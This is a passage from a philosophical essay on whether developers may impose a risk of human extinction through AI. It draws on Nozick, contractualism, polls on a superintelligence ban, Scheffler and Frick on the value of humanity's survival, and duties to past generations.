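Compensation can't benefit someone who has died, but Nozick suggests a partial remedy. A person could sell the right to any compensation his estate would receive if someone's risky act killed him, and enjoy the money while alive. A company would buy many of these rights. But if AI killed everyone, the buyers, insurers and judges would be dead too, so the right to compensation for that event would be worth nothing today.

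Paying everyone beforehand would still be possible in principle. At Jones's figure of $100,000 per American for a 1% risk, this would cost $33 trillion in the United States alone. Even that might be too little. Nozick distinguishes compensation that just makes up for a loss from the price a person would have accepted in a free negotiation. If a company only made up for the loss, it would keep all the gains from the gamble. Some people also wouldn't accept the risk at any price.

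In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm argues that it is wrong to risk a reparable harm greater than people could realistically repair. She also stresses that people who decide about risks are often unsure of the outcome, the probabilities and the right moral principles. A moral limit based on repair must allow some risk of death, or it would forbid driving. But after a fatal crash, other people can at least look after the victim's children, and extinction would leave nobody to do that.

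On Nozick's view, a government that stopped an AI company for these reasons would probably not owe it compensation. Nozick does think that people sometimes owe compensation to those they restrict. If the law bars someone with epilepsy from driving, even though she might never hurt anyone, he thinks the people it protects should help pay for her taxis. But he thinks a manufacturer who wants to use a very risky, efficient process has no such claim against the neighbours who stop him, and an AI company seems much closer to the manufacturer than to the driver.

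### Contractualism and a 1% risk

Contractualism, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers a more systematic way to decide which risks are acceptable. On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one affected could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and don't add them up, so small benefits to a billion people can't outweigh one person's death.

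Suppose a new AI system would give each of 8 billion people a 1% chance of death, and would benefit them very unequally:

- A farmer in Malawi has 40 years left to live and would gain almost nothing.
- An investor in California also has 40 years left and would become extremely rich.
- A cancer patient will otherwise die within a year. If the system works, she has one chance in ten of a cure that gives her another 30 years.

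One view, ex ante contractualism, compares them by what each person can expect before anyone knows what will happen. As Rüger defines it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, people should follow principles that satisfy the strongest individual claim, judged this way. The farmer's expected loss is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 years, or about five months. The patient's expected gain is about 0.99 × 0.1 × 30, or almost three years. Her claim is stronger, so it seems the company may go ahead.

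Without the patient in the example, the company would have to rely on the investor's claim, and it is hard to see why a fortune for someone already comfortable should outweigh a threat to the farmer's life. The result therefore depends on the person with the most to gain. It seems wrong that one very sick person could make endangering everybody permissible. Rüger argues more generally that contractualists would find the implications of the ex ante view very hard to accept.

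The view is more attractive when everyone faces the same gamble for their own benefit. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a limp. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick favours the second because it gives each child better prospects, although about a thousand children will probably die. The AI example differs because the farmer bears the risk mainly for other people's benefit.

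Ex post contractualists look instead at the harm people eventually suffer. Each child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child with a limp, so these contractualists would choose the first vaccine. Applied strictly, this reasoning would forbid many vaccination programmes and most transport, since someone nearly always dies as a result.

AI also differs from the vaccines in that everyone shares the same fate, including the investor and the patient. If each person instead faced a separate 1% risk, about 80 million would die. Each person's prospects are the same in both cases, so an ex ante contractualist treats them alike. An ex post contractualist might discount a complaint by the chance that anyone will end up with it. That chance is almost 100% with separate risks but only 1% with the shared one, so this version would be much more lenient about risking extinction, which seems backwards.

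In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. On this view, even if AI turned out well, the farmer could complain about the years he spent under threat for someone else's gain. Counting both fits the argument from rights better than looking at outcomes alone.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer argues that contractualists should discount complaints by the objective risk, not by the risk as it appears to people with limited knowledge. Facts about how a system works may already settle whether it would kill everyone. The objective risk would then be close to either zero or 100%, rather than 1%, and the farmer would have either almost no complaint or an overwhelming one. Neither he nor the company could tell which, and this is a strong reason to find out before building the system.

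### Who can complain about extinction

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) applies contractualism to extinction itself. She considers four reasons it might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and inflict psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count for a contractualist, because they happen to particular people who could object. Someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything and has no complaint. The end of civilization doesn't by itself give anyone a complaint either, though people who care about civilization may suffer from knowing that it will end.

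For a contractualist, an AI system killing everyone without their consent would still be a terrible wrong. But if people freely stopped having children because they preferred the company of machines, and nobody minded, a contractualist might not object to the resulting extinction.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply that contractualists can grant possible people some claim to exist. They draw on Parfit's suggestion that coming into existence can be good for a person even though never existing wouldn't have been worse for them. Even if they are right, contractualists wouldn't add these claims together, so the argument still wouldn't depend on how many people might live in the future.

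Contractualists who refuse to add up people's complaints have trouble explaining why risking the whole world seems far worse than risking one village. A villager facing a 1% risk of death has much the same complaint in either case. Contractualists can reply that each person loses more in an extinction, since it also kills the friends and relatives who would have survived a local disaster. That explains part of the difference, but people who think billions of deaths are much worse than a thousand will want to add up lives at some point.

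### What could count as humanity's consent

In medicine, the person at risk gives consent after someone has explained the danger. The same standard for AI would require every one of 8 billion people to agree, and a single refusal would stop the project. About a quarter of them are under fifteen and too young to give this kind of consent. If humanity can authorize such a risk at all, some institution would have to decide on everyone's behalf.

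An election can settle a speed limit partly because the losers had a vote and can try to change the result later. An American election on AI would give no vote to the 96% of people who live elsewhere, and nobody could reverse the decision after extinction. There are also limits on what a majority may decide, even in a fair vote. For example, fifty-one villagers can't force the other forty-nine to play Russian roulette.

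Governments acting through a treaty, even an imperfect one, would have a better claim to speak for humanity than the boards of a few companies, because they would represent more people. They could agree on a maximum risk, inspect companies and withhold permission until they were satisfied. Many governments don't answer to their own citizens, though, and people in countries that refused to sign would face the same danger as everyone else. A treaty to forbid a dangerous project is easier to justify than one to permit it, because refusing a gamble with other people's lives takes less authority than accepting one.

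The Statement on Superintelligence makes public approval an explicit condition. The Future of Life Institute launched it on October 22, 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. But the Statement would also let the public refuse a system even if it were safe.

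Early signatories ranged from Bengio and Hinton to Steve Bannon, the evangelical leader Walter Kim and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 in 2026. That is a lot for an open letter, but only about one person in 60,000 worldwide. The Statement doesn't define strong public support or explain whose support would count.

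### What the polls show

A poll can't authorize anything, because respondents have no power to accept a risk for anyone else. It can show whether people object. The results depend a good deal on what pollsters ask:

- In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute had YouGov survey 1,118 Americans. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.
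- The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025. It found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.
- In March 2026, 69% of 1,004 likely US voters wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until it is proven safe, according to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).
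- In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about competing approaches. A majority supported measures for safe deployment over either an outright ban or no regulation.
- In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against.
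- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults from September 16 to 18. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, but many wanted to slow it down.

Some of these organizations campaign for AI regulation, but polls by news organizations find similar concern. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

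A person can want ordinary AI to continue more slowly and still want a ban on superintelligence, so the 68% support for the bill and the CBS result need not conflict. The Data for Progress question also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so it doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

There is less evidence from other countries. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France) for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026. Irtafax reports that 45% to 51% agreed that AI is already advanced enough and that its development should pause, while 31% to 40% preferred to continue towards more powerful models. These countries together have less than a tenth of the world's population. People in India or Nigeria might answer quite differently, especially if they expect AI to provide medical care and teaching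 they don't have now.

Americans favoured a pause by 48% to 31% in the same poll, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The 31% may be willing to accept the risk for themselves, but they can't accept it for their neighbours. People can also expect superintelligence without accepting it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey found that most Americans thought companies would develop it anyway. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, sounded more resigned than consenting when he told the AP that he had no way to control where AI was going.

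The polls therefore support the claim that developers lack public approval, at least in the richer countries where pollsters have asked. They don't show that people want to give up AI.

### Deaths from delay

Patients who might have been cured by faster AI haven't consented to a delay either. Someone could argue that if a company needs everyone's permission to build superintelligence, a government should need everyone's permission to postpone it.

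The usual answer is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If an AI system kills a patient, its developers have helped to cause her death, but if she dies of cancer during a pause, the government has failed to save her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes the basic layer of Nozick's later ethics as a set of negative rights, or rights against interference. Such a right protects the patient from people who would endanger her but doesn't entitle her to a cure that nobody has invented.

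But a government that bans AI development stops other people from attempting a rescue, rather than just declining to attempt one itself. This can still be right if the rescuers would endanger others. The police may stop an ambulance from racing through a crowded playground, even though the patient inside never agreed to wait. They should probably let it through if the danger to the children is tiny. So the difference between doing and allowing harm gives the people put at risk a stronger claim than the patient's, but their claim may not prevail if the risk is small enough.

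Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), in *The paralysis argument*, think the distinction between causing and allowing harm creates a problem. Everyday actions have enormous, unforeseeable long-run consequences. Driving to a shop delays other cars by a few seconds, which can change whom people meet and eventually who lives and who dies. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, people should apparently do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill suggest accepting a demanding duty to help others, focused on the long term, which is awkward for someone trying to do without longtermism. One can reply that drivers aren't responsible for effects nobody could foresee, but AI developers can't say the same if they have already warned that their work might kill everyone.

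The argument from consent supports stopping dangerous projects until developers reduce the risk to a level people accept from other industries, or until a legitimate public body allows the projects to continue. It puts the burden of proof on the developers. It doesn't support a permanent ban on safe AI, and it gives no reason to deflect an asteroid, because nobody imposes that risk. Anyone who thinks humanity should also survive natural dangers needs a different argument.

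## The value of humanity's survival apart from the number of future lives

Although an asteroid can't wrong anyone, most people would think it terrible if one ended human history, and not only because of the deaths. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that killing the last 1% of humanity would be worse than killing the first 99%, because of all the happiness that future people might have had. He expected most people to disagree.

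If we don't count future lives, it is harder to say what makes extinction bad beyond the deaths it causes. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, many of them horribly and too young. The main difference seems to be that in that case other people will survive them. This may matter because the living need successors, or because humanity is valuable in itself.

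### What the living would lose

In *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures published as *Death and the Afterlife* in 2013, Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Scheffler thinks most people would be deeply dismayed, because people who value something want it to last. Few would be indifferent just because they wouldn't be there to see it, so they must care about more than their own experiences. They must also care about more than the best consequences, since few would try to work out whether the end of all joy outweighs the end of all torture.

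The asteroid also kills everyone's surviving friends and children, and horror at their deaths might explain the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no one has been born for more than twenty-five years. People can live out their lives, but no one will come after them. James imagines widespread apathy. Scheffler assumes only that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become detached from them.

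A cancer researcher would have reason to be discouraged, because a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help only the patients who are left. Much of politics, engineering and environmental protection would have the same problem. People who maintain a tradition would know that it was about to end. Scheffler is less sure about novels and historical research, and he wonders whether even an excellent meal would be as rewarding. Relief from severe pain would still matter, and so, he thinks, would friendship. Buying a hotel in Monopoly would have as much point as before, because it matters only within the game.

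People are willing to do cancer research even though they may die before anyone finds a cure. Their work would still have a point after they died, but not if everyone else died too. Extinction can therefore be a loss to people alive now even if it shortens none of their lives. This gives them a reason to prevent some catastrophes that the present-generation case leaves out. For example, if AI killed everyone in 2150, some people alive in 2026 would have spent their careers on work that came to nothing.

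### Would people really lose heart?

Nobody can test Scheffler's forecast, and he admits that such guesses are unreliable. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive both scenarios quite well. The cancer researcher could look after the ageing population instead, and might find that just as worthwhile. If enough good projects remained, people's lives might go about as well as before, although they would still have something to mourn. Someone who lives mainly for friends, food and music might hardly change.

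Scheffler can accept much of this. He says "we" to mean himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, and he mainly has in mind people who don't expect to survive their own deaths. Those who believe in a personal life after death might find the end of humanity less threatening. He thinks this is a danger of the belief, since it could reconcile them too easily to the disappearance of life on Earth.

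Scheffler also makes the bolder claim that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. He points out that nobody treats the approaching deaths of everyone now alive as a crisis, whereas universal infertility would cause turmoil. But people in an infertile world would face both their own deaths and the end of humanity, so their despair wouldn't show which is worse. He would also choose, without hesitation, to die sooner and let humanity continue rather than live longer as the only person on Earth. Many people would make the same choice, but partly because they'd hate to be alone. A fairer test would offer everyone now alive twenty extra years on condition that nobody else is ever born. People might well disagree about that offer, and Scheffler's case against extinction doesn't require them all to refuse it.

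### A forecast about feelings, or a reason to act

Even if Scheffler is right about how people would feel, they might be making a mistake. He distinguishes three claims:

- **Attitudinal:** if people lost confidence that others would live after them, many things would matter less to them.
- **Evaluative:** those things really would be less valuable if no one came after.
- **Justificatory:** people have good reason to attach importance to those things only if others will in fact come after them.

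The infertility case directly supports only the attitudinal claim. It also suggests that people tacitly accept the evaluative and justificatory claims, though Scheffler allows that both could be false. He imagines a drug that would make people in the infertile world believe that humanity had a future. The drug would restore their enthusiasm, but few of them would expect, before taking it, that it would make their work worthwhile again.

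The distinction matters for AI because a catastrophe could come without warning. People who don't know that extinction is coming won't lose heart, so the attitudinal claim gives no reason to prevent it. But if the evaluative claim is true, they still lose something, because their work has less point than they believed. This is very plausible for someone developing ways to make buildings safer in earthquakes. It is less obvious for someone who proves a theorem, which might be just as fine an achievement if no one ever reads it. Scheffler sees some appeal in both views of intellectual work.

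*Why worry about future generations?* (Scheffler, 2018) gives four reasons for concern. One is that present projects depend on future people. People may also love humanity, and they value things that would vanish with it, such as beautiful singing and hilarious jokes. The fourth reason is reciprocity, since future people depend on the living for their existence and the living depend on future people for part of the value of what they do.

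The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who reviewed the book, doubts that these reasons are an alternative to the usual utilitarian one. She argues that saying people love humanity describes their concern without justifying it. If the point is that future generations make our own lives better, she finds it somewhat grotesque to dwell on this when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler replies that our interest in future people's survival is not the only reason they matter to us. Greaves answers that if they matter in their own right, he has returned to the utilitarian account.

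She is right that self-interest can't be the only motive, since a decent cancer researcher wants the cure for the patients' sake. But her last step doesn't follow, because someone can think it matters that there are future generations without measuring their value as a utilitarian total, and so without thinking it matters more if they are larger.

### Humanity must end some day

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. His refusal raises a problem for Scheffler. If extinction next century would make present work pointless, it isn't obvious why extinction in a billion years wouldn't.

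Scheffler thinks people need humanity to last a long time, but not forever. He isn't sure that they have a reason for this attitude, and suspects that they just don't know how to think about billions of years. But many projects do give people a reason, because the value of these projects depends on humanity lasting for a long time, but not forever. A bridge designed to stand for a century needs people to cross it for a century. A medicine that relieves suffering for fifty generations does a great deal of good even if humanity ends after that.

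Jim Holt, in The New York Review of Books, sees this as a way to avoid becoming a moral slave to the future. On his view, the living should protect the future far enough ahead to give their own values a hope of being realised, and leave the rest to later generations. This limits how much the living must sacrifice, but the limit is vague.

Some generation must still be the last, so preventing extinction this century may only mean that later people face the infertile world's despair. Scheffler mentions the philosopher James Lenman's argument that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no difference whether humanity's inevitable end comes sooner or later, though Lenman accepts that each generation has good reasons of its own to want it later. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He even expects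 that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening the end. Scheffler therefore gives people a strong reason to postpone extinction well beyond their own lifetimes, but no reason to think that a history with more generations is better.

### Humanity as valuable in itself

Johann Frick's "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's projects. Frick thinks that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth valuing for its own sake. His argument runs roughly like this:

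1. Humanity has final value.
2. The right response to something with this kind of value is to help sustain it.
3. Sustaining humanity requires enough people to carry it on, but not as many as possible.
4. So there is reason to prevent extinction, however many or few people would live in the future.

The third premise is less strange than it may sound. Someone who values the Welsh language wants it to keep having speakers, but needn't think that twice as many speakers would make it twice as valuable. Similarly, Frick can agree with Parfit that killing the last 1% of people would be a special disaster without counting their possible descendants. He would need other reasons, which are easy to find, to explain why the first 99% of deaths are terrible.

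This view also supports building refuges for the survivors of a catastrophe, because refuges might save humanity even though they would save very few lives. The same reasoning applies to asteroids, since the value of humanity doesn't depend on who or what threatens it.

The first premise is the hardest to defend. A critic might point to wars and factory farms and ask what is so valuable about humanity. Frick's supporters can point to art, knowledge and love, while many religious believers would say that God made human beings in his image. But if the value lies only in particular achievements, it isn't clear that humanity has value beyond them.

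In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns objects that Frick seems to treat humanity almost as a corporate entity, separate from the people who belong to it. Treating it that way would be worrying if it led someone to sacrifice people for an abstraction. But a language is also more than its present speakers, and people can reasonably want it to survive without thinking it has interests of its own.

### If everyone chose to have no children

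If everyone freely decided not to have children and the last people died peacefully in old age, Finneron-Burns's contractualist might have no objection. Parfit (2017) thought that any principle that permitted this was deeply mistaken, because our successors might achieve so much over the next million or billion years, here and elsewhere in the galaxy. That reason relies on a very long future, whereas Frick can say more simply that something valuable would be gone.

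It doesn't follow that any particular person would act wrongly by not having children. If every couple had one child, the population would roughly halve each generation, and it would take 23 generations to fall from 8 billion to below a thousand. Frick's argument therefore gives hardly anyone today a reason to have a child. It would apply much more directly if only a few hundred fertile people were left. Even then, a person could surely refuse burdens as large as pregnancy and parenthood. A society might have good reason to make parenthood easier, but the value of humanity wouldn't entitle it to force anyone to have children.

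On Scheffler's view, how much people would lose by choosing not to have children depends largely on why they chose it. If they no longer cared what happened after their deaths, they might lose little. But if each couple preferred to remain childless while hoping that others would have children, they would have brought about the infertile world by accident, and nearly everyone would regret it.

Beard and Kaczmarek criticize Frick as well as Finneron-Burns. If possible people have some claim to exist, even a freely chosen extinction could have victims. That would explain why such an extinction is wrong, but it would also raise the awkward question of whether an ordinary couple who stop at two children wrong the others they could have had.

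### Machine successors that kill no one

Suppose the last people die of old age while intelligent machines carry on with science, music and philosophy. Nobody has killed or deceived anyone. A utilitarian who thought the machines were conscious and happy might welcome the change.

In a footnote, Scheffler imagines that humans are about to disappear but that a new species of nonhuman persons appears on Earth. People might care about the survival of persons in general, of humans in particular, or of anyone who shares their values and continues their traditions. Scheffler thinks shared values matter but aren't enough. The new species might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good as human survival. He suggests that people like to think of the future as a party they had to leave early, and that few would feel at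 home at a party of strangers from another species.

Machines trained on human writing would have a closer connection to us than Scheffler's sudden arrivals. In his later book, he wrote that what matters is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue". Crocker (2021) replies that Scheffler's reasons for caring about our successors would still apply if the causal links to them were very unfamiliar. If so, being built by engineers wouldn't by itself disqualify the machines as heirs. A mathematician could hope that the machines would extend her work, although a cancer researcher's cure would no longer have patients.

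All this assumes that the machines are persons. If they had no experiences, they might play music forever without anyone hearing it. So even someone who would accept conscious successors has a strong reason not to hand over the world before finding out whether the machines are conscious, because nobody could reverse the decision.

Frick's view seems to support a firmer objection to machines replacing humanity. Mogensen groups him with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something slightly better. A family may reasonably refuse to swap its old house for a slightly nicer one. Likewise, it would be a loss if machines replaced humanity, even if their civilization were just as good. This preference need not be absolute, so it leaves open what to do if the machines' civilization would be vastly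 better.

### Surviving without directing the future

Frick seems to mean more by "humanity" than the human species. As Finneron-Burns reports, he imagines generations of human beings who know nothing of those before them and have to start from scratch each time. He says the species survives in this case, but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. If he meant only the species, his argument would give no reason to object to disempowerment that leaves people alive and comfortable, since the species would survive.

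Disempowered people could still teach their children songs and history, so they wouldn't lose everything that Frick's isolated generations lose. Anyone who objects to their condition has to think that humanity's value lies partly in people deciding together how to live. The more humanity's value lies in its culture and self-government, the worse disempowerment looks, but the easier it is to imagine machines inheriting what matters. Someone who objects to both disempowerment and machine successors therefore has to hold that it matters that human beings in particular continue and direct humanity's history.

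Scheffler has a more direct reason to worry about disempowerment, because he wants the chain of generations to continue in conditions that allow people to flourish. Disempowerment would also affect some present projects much more than others. A cure for cancer would still help patients if machines ran the hospitals. If machines did all the research too, patients would still be cured. Scientists might miss being needed, but Greaves doubts that the wish to be needed is healthy. Someone who has spent her life building democratic institutions would lose more, because she wanted people to govern themselves, which good government by machines wouldn't achieve.

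## Duties to past generations

Many people feel that a generation that let human history end would fail its ancestors, even though most of the people who built today's institutions are dead and can no longer be disappointed. Ord develops this feeling into an argument in *The Precipice* and in a 2019 talk, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord starts from the fact that people cooperate across time as well as space. If each generation had to learn everything again, nobody could have made even a crude iron shovel. People have farms, writing, songs and laws because some ten thousand generations learned from their parents, made small improvements and taught their children. About 100 billion of these people are dead, and the living can't return the favour. Ord thinks that if we allowed an existential catastrophe, we would fail them by not achieving the just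 world they hoped for, by betraying their trust that we would preserve their legacy and pass it on, and by neglecting any duty we have to help the next generation as they helped us. He concludes that people who neglect existential risk might be wronging the people of the past as well as those of the future.

Cologne Cathedral is a smaller example of the same kind of cooperation. Builders began it in 1248 and gave up in the sixteenth century, leaving a crane on an unfinished tower for about three hundred years. Work resumed in 1842, and builders completed the towers in 1880, following a medieval drawing of the west front. No one who laid the foundations can have expected to see it finished. Stonemasons still replace weathered blocks.

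### Burke's partnership

The idea goes back at least to 1790, when Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, attacked the revolutionaries for treating the state like a pepper and coffee business that its partners can dissolve whenever they like. Burke thought society was a partnership in science, art and virtue whose aims take many generations to achieve, and that its members therefore include the dead and the unborn as well as the living.

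Burke was defending inherited institutions and property, not thinking about extinction. He believed that God had willed the state and joined the visible world to an invisible one. Some Christians still read him this way, and Word on Fire, a Catholic publisher, likens his partnership to the communion of saints. Someone who doesn't share these beliefs needs another reason to accept the partnership.

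Dees (2023), in *A Partnership for the Ages*, argues that generations have obligations to one another because these obligations generally advance the interests of them all. He thinks the language of contracts is misleading, because the generations never agreed to anything and an offending generation is never around when the injured one could complain. He compares society to a marriage, in which one goal is for the relationship itself to continue. On his view, no generation should impose a duty on others that it won't accept itself, so if we expect our successors to look after what we leave them, we should look after what we received.

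Dees limits the partnership to societies no larger than nations, and he doesn't think modern France is in one with ancient Gaul. Ord's chain includes the whole species, though a German today might wonder what she shares with a hunter who lived in Australia 40,000 years ago. The argument about extinction may not need a partnership that large. Extinction would end every national partnership at once, so each society would have its own reason to prevent it.

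Burke's opponents objected to letting the dead bind the living. Thomas Paine asked how one "nonentity" could have obligations to another, when the dead no longer exist and the unborn don't exist yet. Thomas Jefferson also wanted to free the living from their ancestors' laws, but he held that the earth belongs to them "in usufruct", a right to use property and enjoy its fruits without damaging it. So one can reject Burke's reverence for tradition and still think that each generation should hand on the world in good condition.

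### Four versions of the argument

Ord combines several ideas that have different premises:

- **Gratitude:** Earlier generations gave us enormous benefits, often at a cost to themselves. People who receive such benefits ought to be grateful, and a grateful person doesn't carelessly destroy a gift.
- **A debt paid forward:** We have gained from a practice in which each generation helps the next. People who gain from such a practice ought to contribute when their turn comes. We can't repay the dead, so we should help our successors.
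- **Trusteeship:** Earlier generations left an inheritance for later people as well as for us. Someone who holds property partly for others may use it but not ruin it, so we should pass it on.
- **Respect for sacrifice:** Some people gave up a great deal so that later people could achieve something good. Those who benefit wrong them by wasting the opportunity, and extinction would waste it.

These ideas would have had different implications for the citizens of Cologne in 1842. Gratitude gave them a reason to look after the part of the cathedral that already stood. Respect for the builders' sacrifices gave them a reason to finish it. They could instead have met their debt to the past by helping the next generation, which might have needed a hospital more than a finished cathedral.

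The economist Partha Dasgupta describes each generation as a trustee in *The Repugnance of Human Extinction*, a Literary Hub excerpt from his 2026 book. He thinks each generation receives cultural, moral, natural and manufactured assets on the understanding that it will pass them on. It may adapt them as circumstances and knowledge change. The builders in Cologne did this when they put an iron frame under the cathedral's roof.

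Dasgupta mentions Kant's worry that earlier generations carry burdens only for the sake of later ones, and that only the last will live in the completed building. If humanity ended now, people alive today would be in that privileged position. They would have taken from everyone before them and passed on nothing. The idea that we owe later generations something in return for what earlier ones gave us explains quite well why that seems unfair, at least if people today could have prevented humanity's end.

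### Can the dead be wronged?

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and once it has come we no longer exist. If so, nobody can harm a mason who died in 1300, because he no longer exists.

People often talk as though the dead can be harmed. Dees gives the example of a grandmother who asked for burial beside her husband of 55 years. If her family put her in another crypt, most people would think the family had harmed her interests. He also mentions David Hume, who wanted Adam Smith to publish the *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* after Hume's death, which Smith didn't do. These examples show what people believe, but an Epicurean can say the belief is mistaken.

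In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagines a woman who spends thirty years building up an institution. It collapses a month before her death, but her friends hide the news and she dies content. Many people would say that the collapse harmed her, because it destroyed what she had worked for. If the institution had collapsed shortly after her death instead, she would have known and felt the same things, so it's hard to see why only the earlier collapse should count as a misfortune for her.

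George Pitcher's "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) argues that a later event can harm someone who has died without changing the past, and Feinberg accepted the argument. The victim is the person as she was while alive. Pitcher, writing when Ronald Reagan was president, observed that if the world blew up under the next president, it would already have been true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. The explosion would make this true without causing anything to happen in the past. In the same way, human extinction in 2040 could make it true that a mason in 1300 had worked for a future that would never come.

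An Epicurean can refuse the first step and deny that even the earlier collapse harmed Feinberg's woman, because she never felt anything. This is consistent, but it implies that a man whose wife and friends all secretly despise him loses nothing as long as they keep up the act, which seems hard to accept. The case that the dead can be wronged is therefore fairly good, but it applies only to people who cared about what would happen after them, so a mason who thought only about his wages has a much weaker claim to have been wronged.

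If Epicurus is right that the dead cannot be harmed, the argument from sacrifice fails, because it depends on the claim that we can wrong the people who made the sacrifices. The duty to pay forward and the duty of trusteeship could partly survive as duties to children who are already alive. Gratitude might still be part of a good character even if ingratitude harmed no one.

### A liver transplant and a unanimous choice

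Kaczmarek and Beard (2020), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, give the most developed argument from sacrifice. In their main example, Jeff needs a liver transplant. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Michael had no duty to help and Jeff promised him nothing, but Jeff still seems to have wronged him.

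They generalise from this case roughly as follows:

1. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice that goes beyond her duty, reasonably believing that it will allow others to achieve a greater good.
2. If those others fail to promote that good, they wrong her.
3. Many people in the past sacrificed life, limb or livelihood for the good of posterity.
4. If humanity caused its own extinction, it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.
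5. So causing extinction would wrong those people, even if everyone alive agreed to it.

A contractualist may find that nobody alive now or in the future has a complaint against a freely chosen extinction, but Kaczmarek and Beard argue that people in the past do.

In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that extinction would make past sacrifices less worthwhile than they could have been, but not pointless. Vaccinators had wiped out smallpox by 1980, and the people they saved would still have lived even if humanity died out tomorrow. Cologne Cathedral has already sheltered worshippers for about seven centuries.

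This reply would make the number of future people matter again, which is part of what the argument was supposed to avoid and doesn't happen in the other three versions. Kaczmarek and Beard think it is always better to make a sacrifice more worthwhile, and they count good future lives among the benefits, so more future lives would presumably mean a stronger complaint from the dead. Their reason for caring about those lives still differs from the longtermist one, since the duty is owed only to the people who made the sacrifices.

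In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns objects that Kaczmarek and Beard haven't shown that coming into existence benefits anyone. They answer with the example of Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who helped avert nuclear war. Many people alive today would never have been born if that war had happened, so they aren't better off than they would otherwise have been. These people are still grateful, which suggests that they regard existence as a benefit, though they might just admire the officers' courage and be glad that millions of others didn't die.

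### Gifts nobody asked for

The citizens of Cologne in 1842 had inherited a half-built cathedral they hadn't asked for. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick doubts that unrequested gifts create debts. He imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns spending a day playing records and telling stories over it. You have enjoyed listening for 138 days when your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to give up your day, just as nobody may hand you a book you didn't order and then demand payment.

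Finneron-Burns makes the related objection that trust can't be betrayed without a prior agreement. Suppose someone gives her neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will set up a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen. Finneron-Burns doesn't think they have betrayed her. Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours have betrayed her but may be justified. She trusted them to respond to the moral reasons her sacrifice created, but saving the money for college would have been a sacrifice for them too, perhaps one too large for her to expect.

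Nozick seems right about debts in the strict sense, since nobody could say how much a person owes for the alphabet, and nobody can refuse to learn a first language to avoid a debt. But his example is about whether you have to contribute, not whether you may damage the loudspeakers. A person who owes nothing for a gift can still have a reason not to destroy it, and the less they would gain by destroying it, the weaker their excuse.

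### Ancestors with other aims

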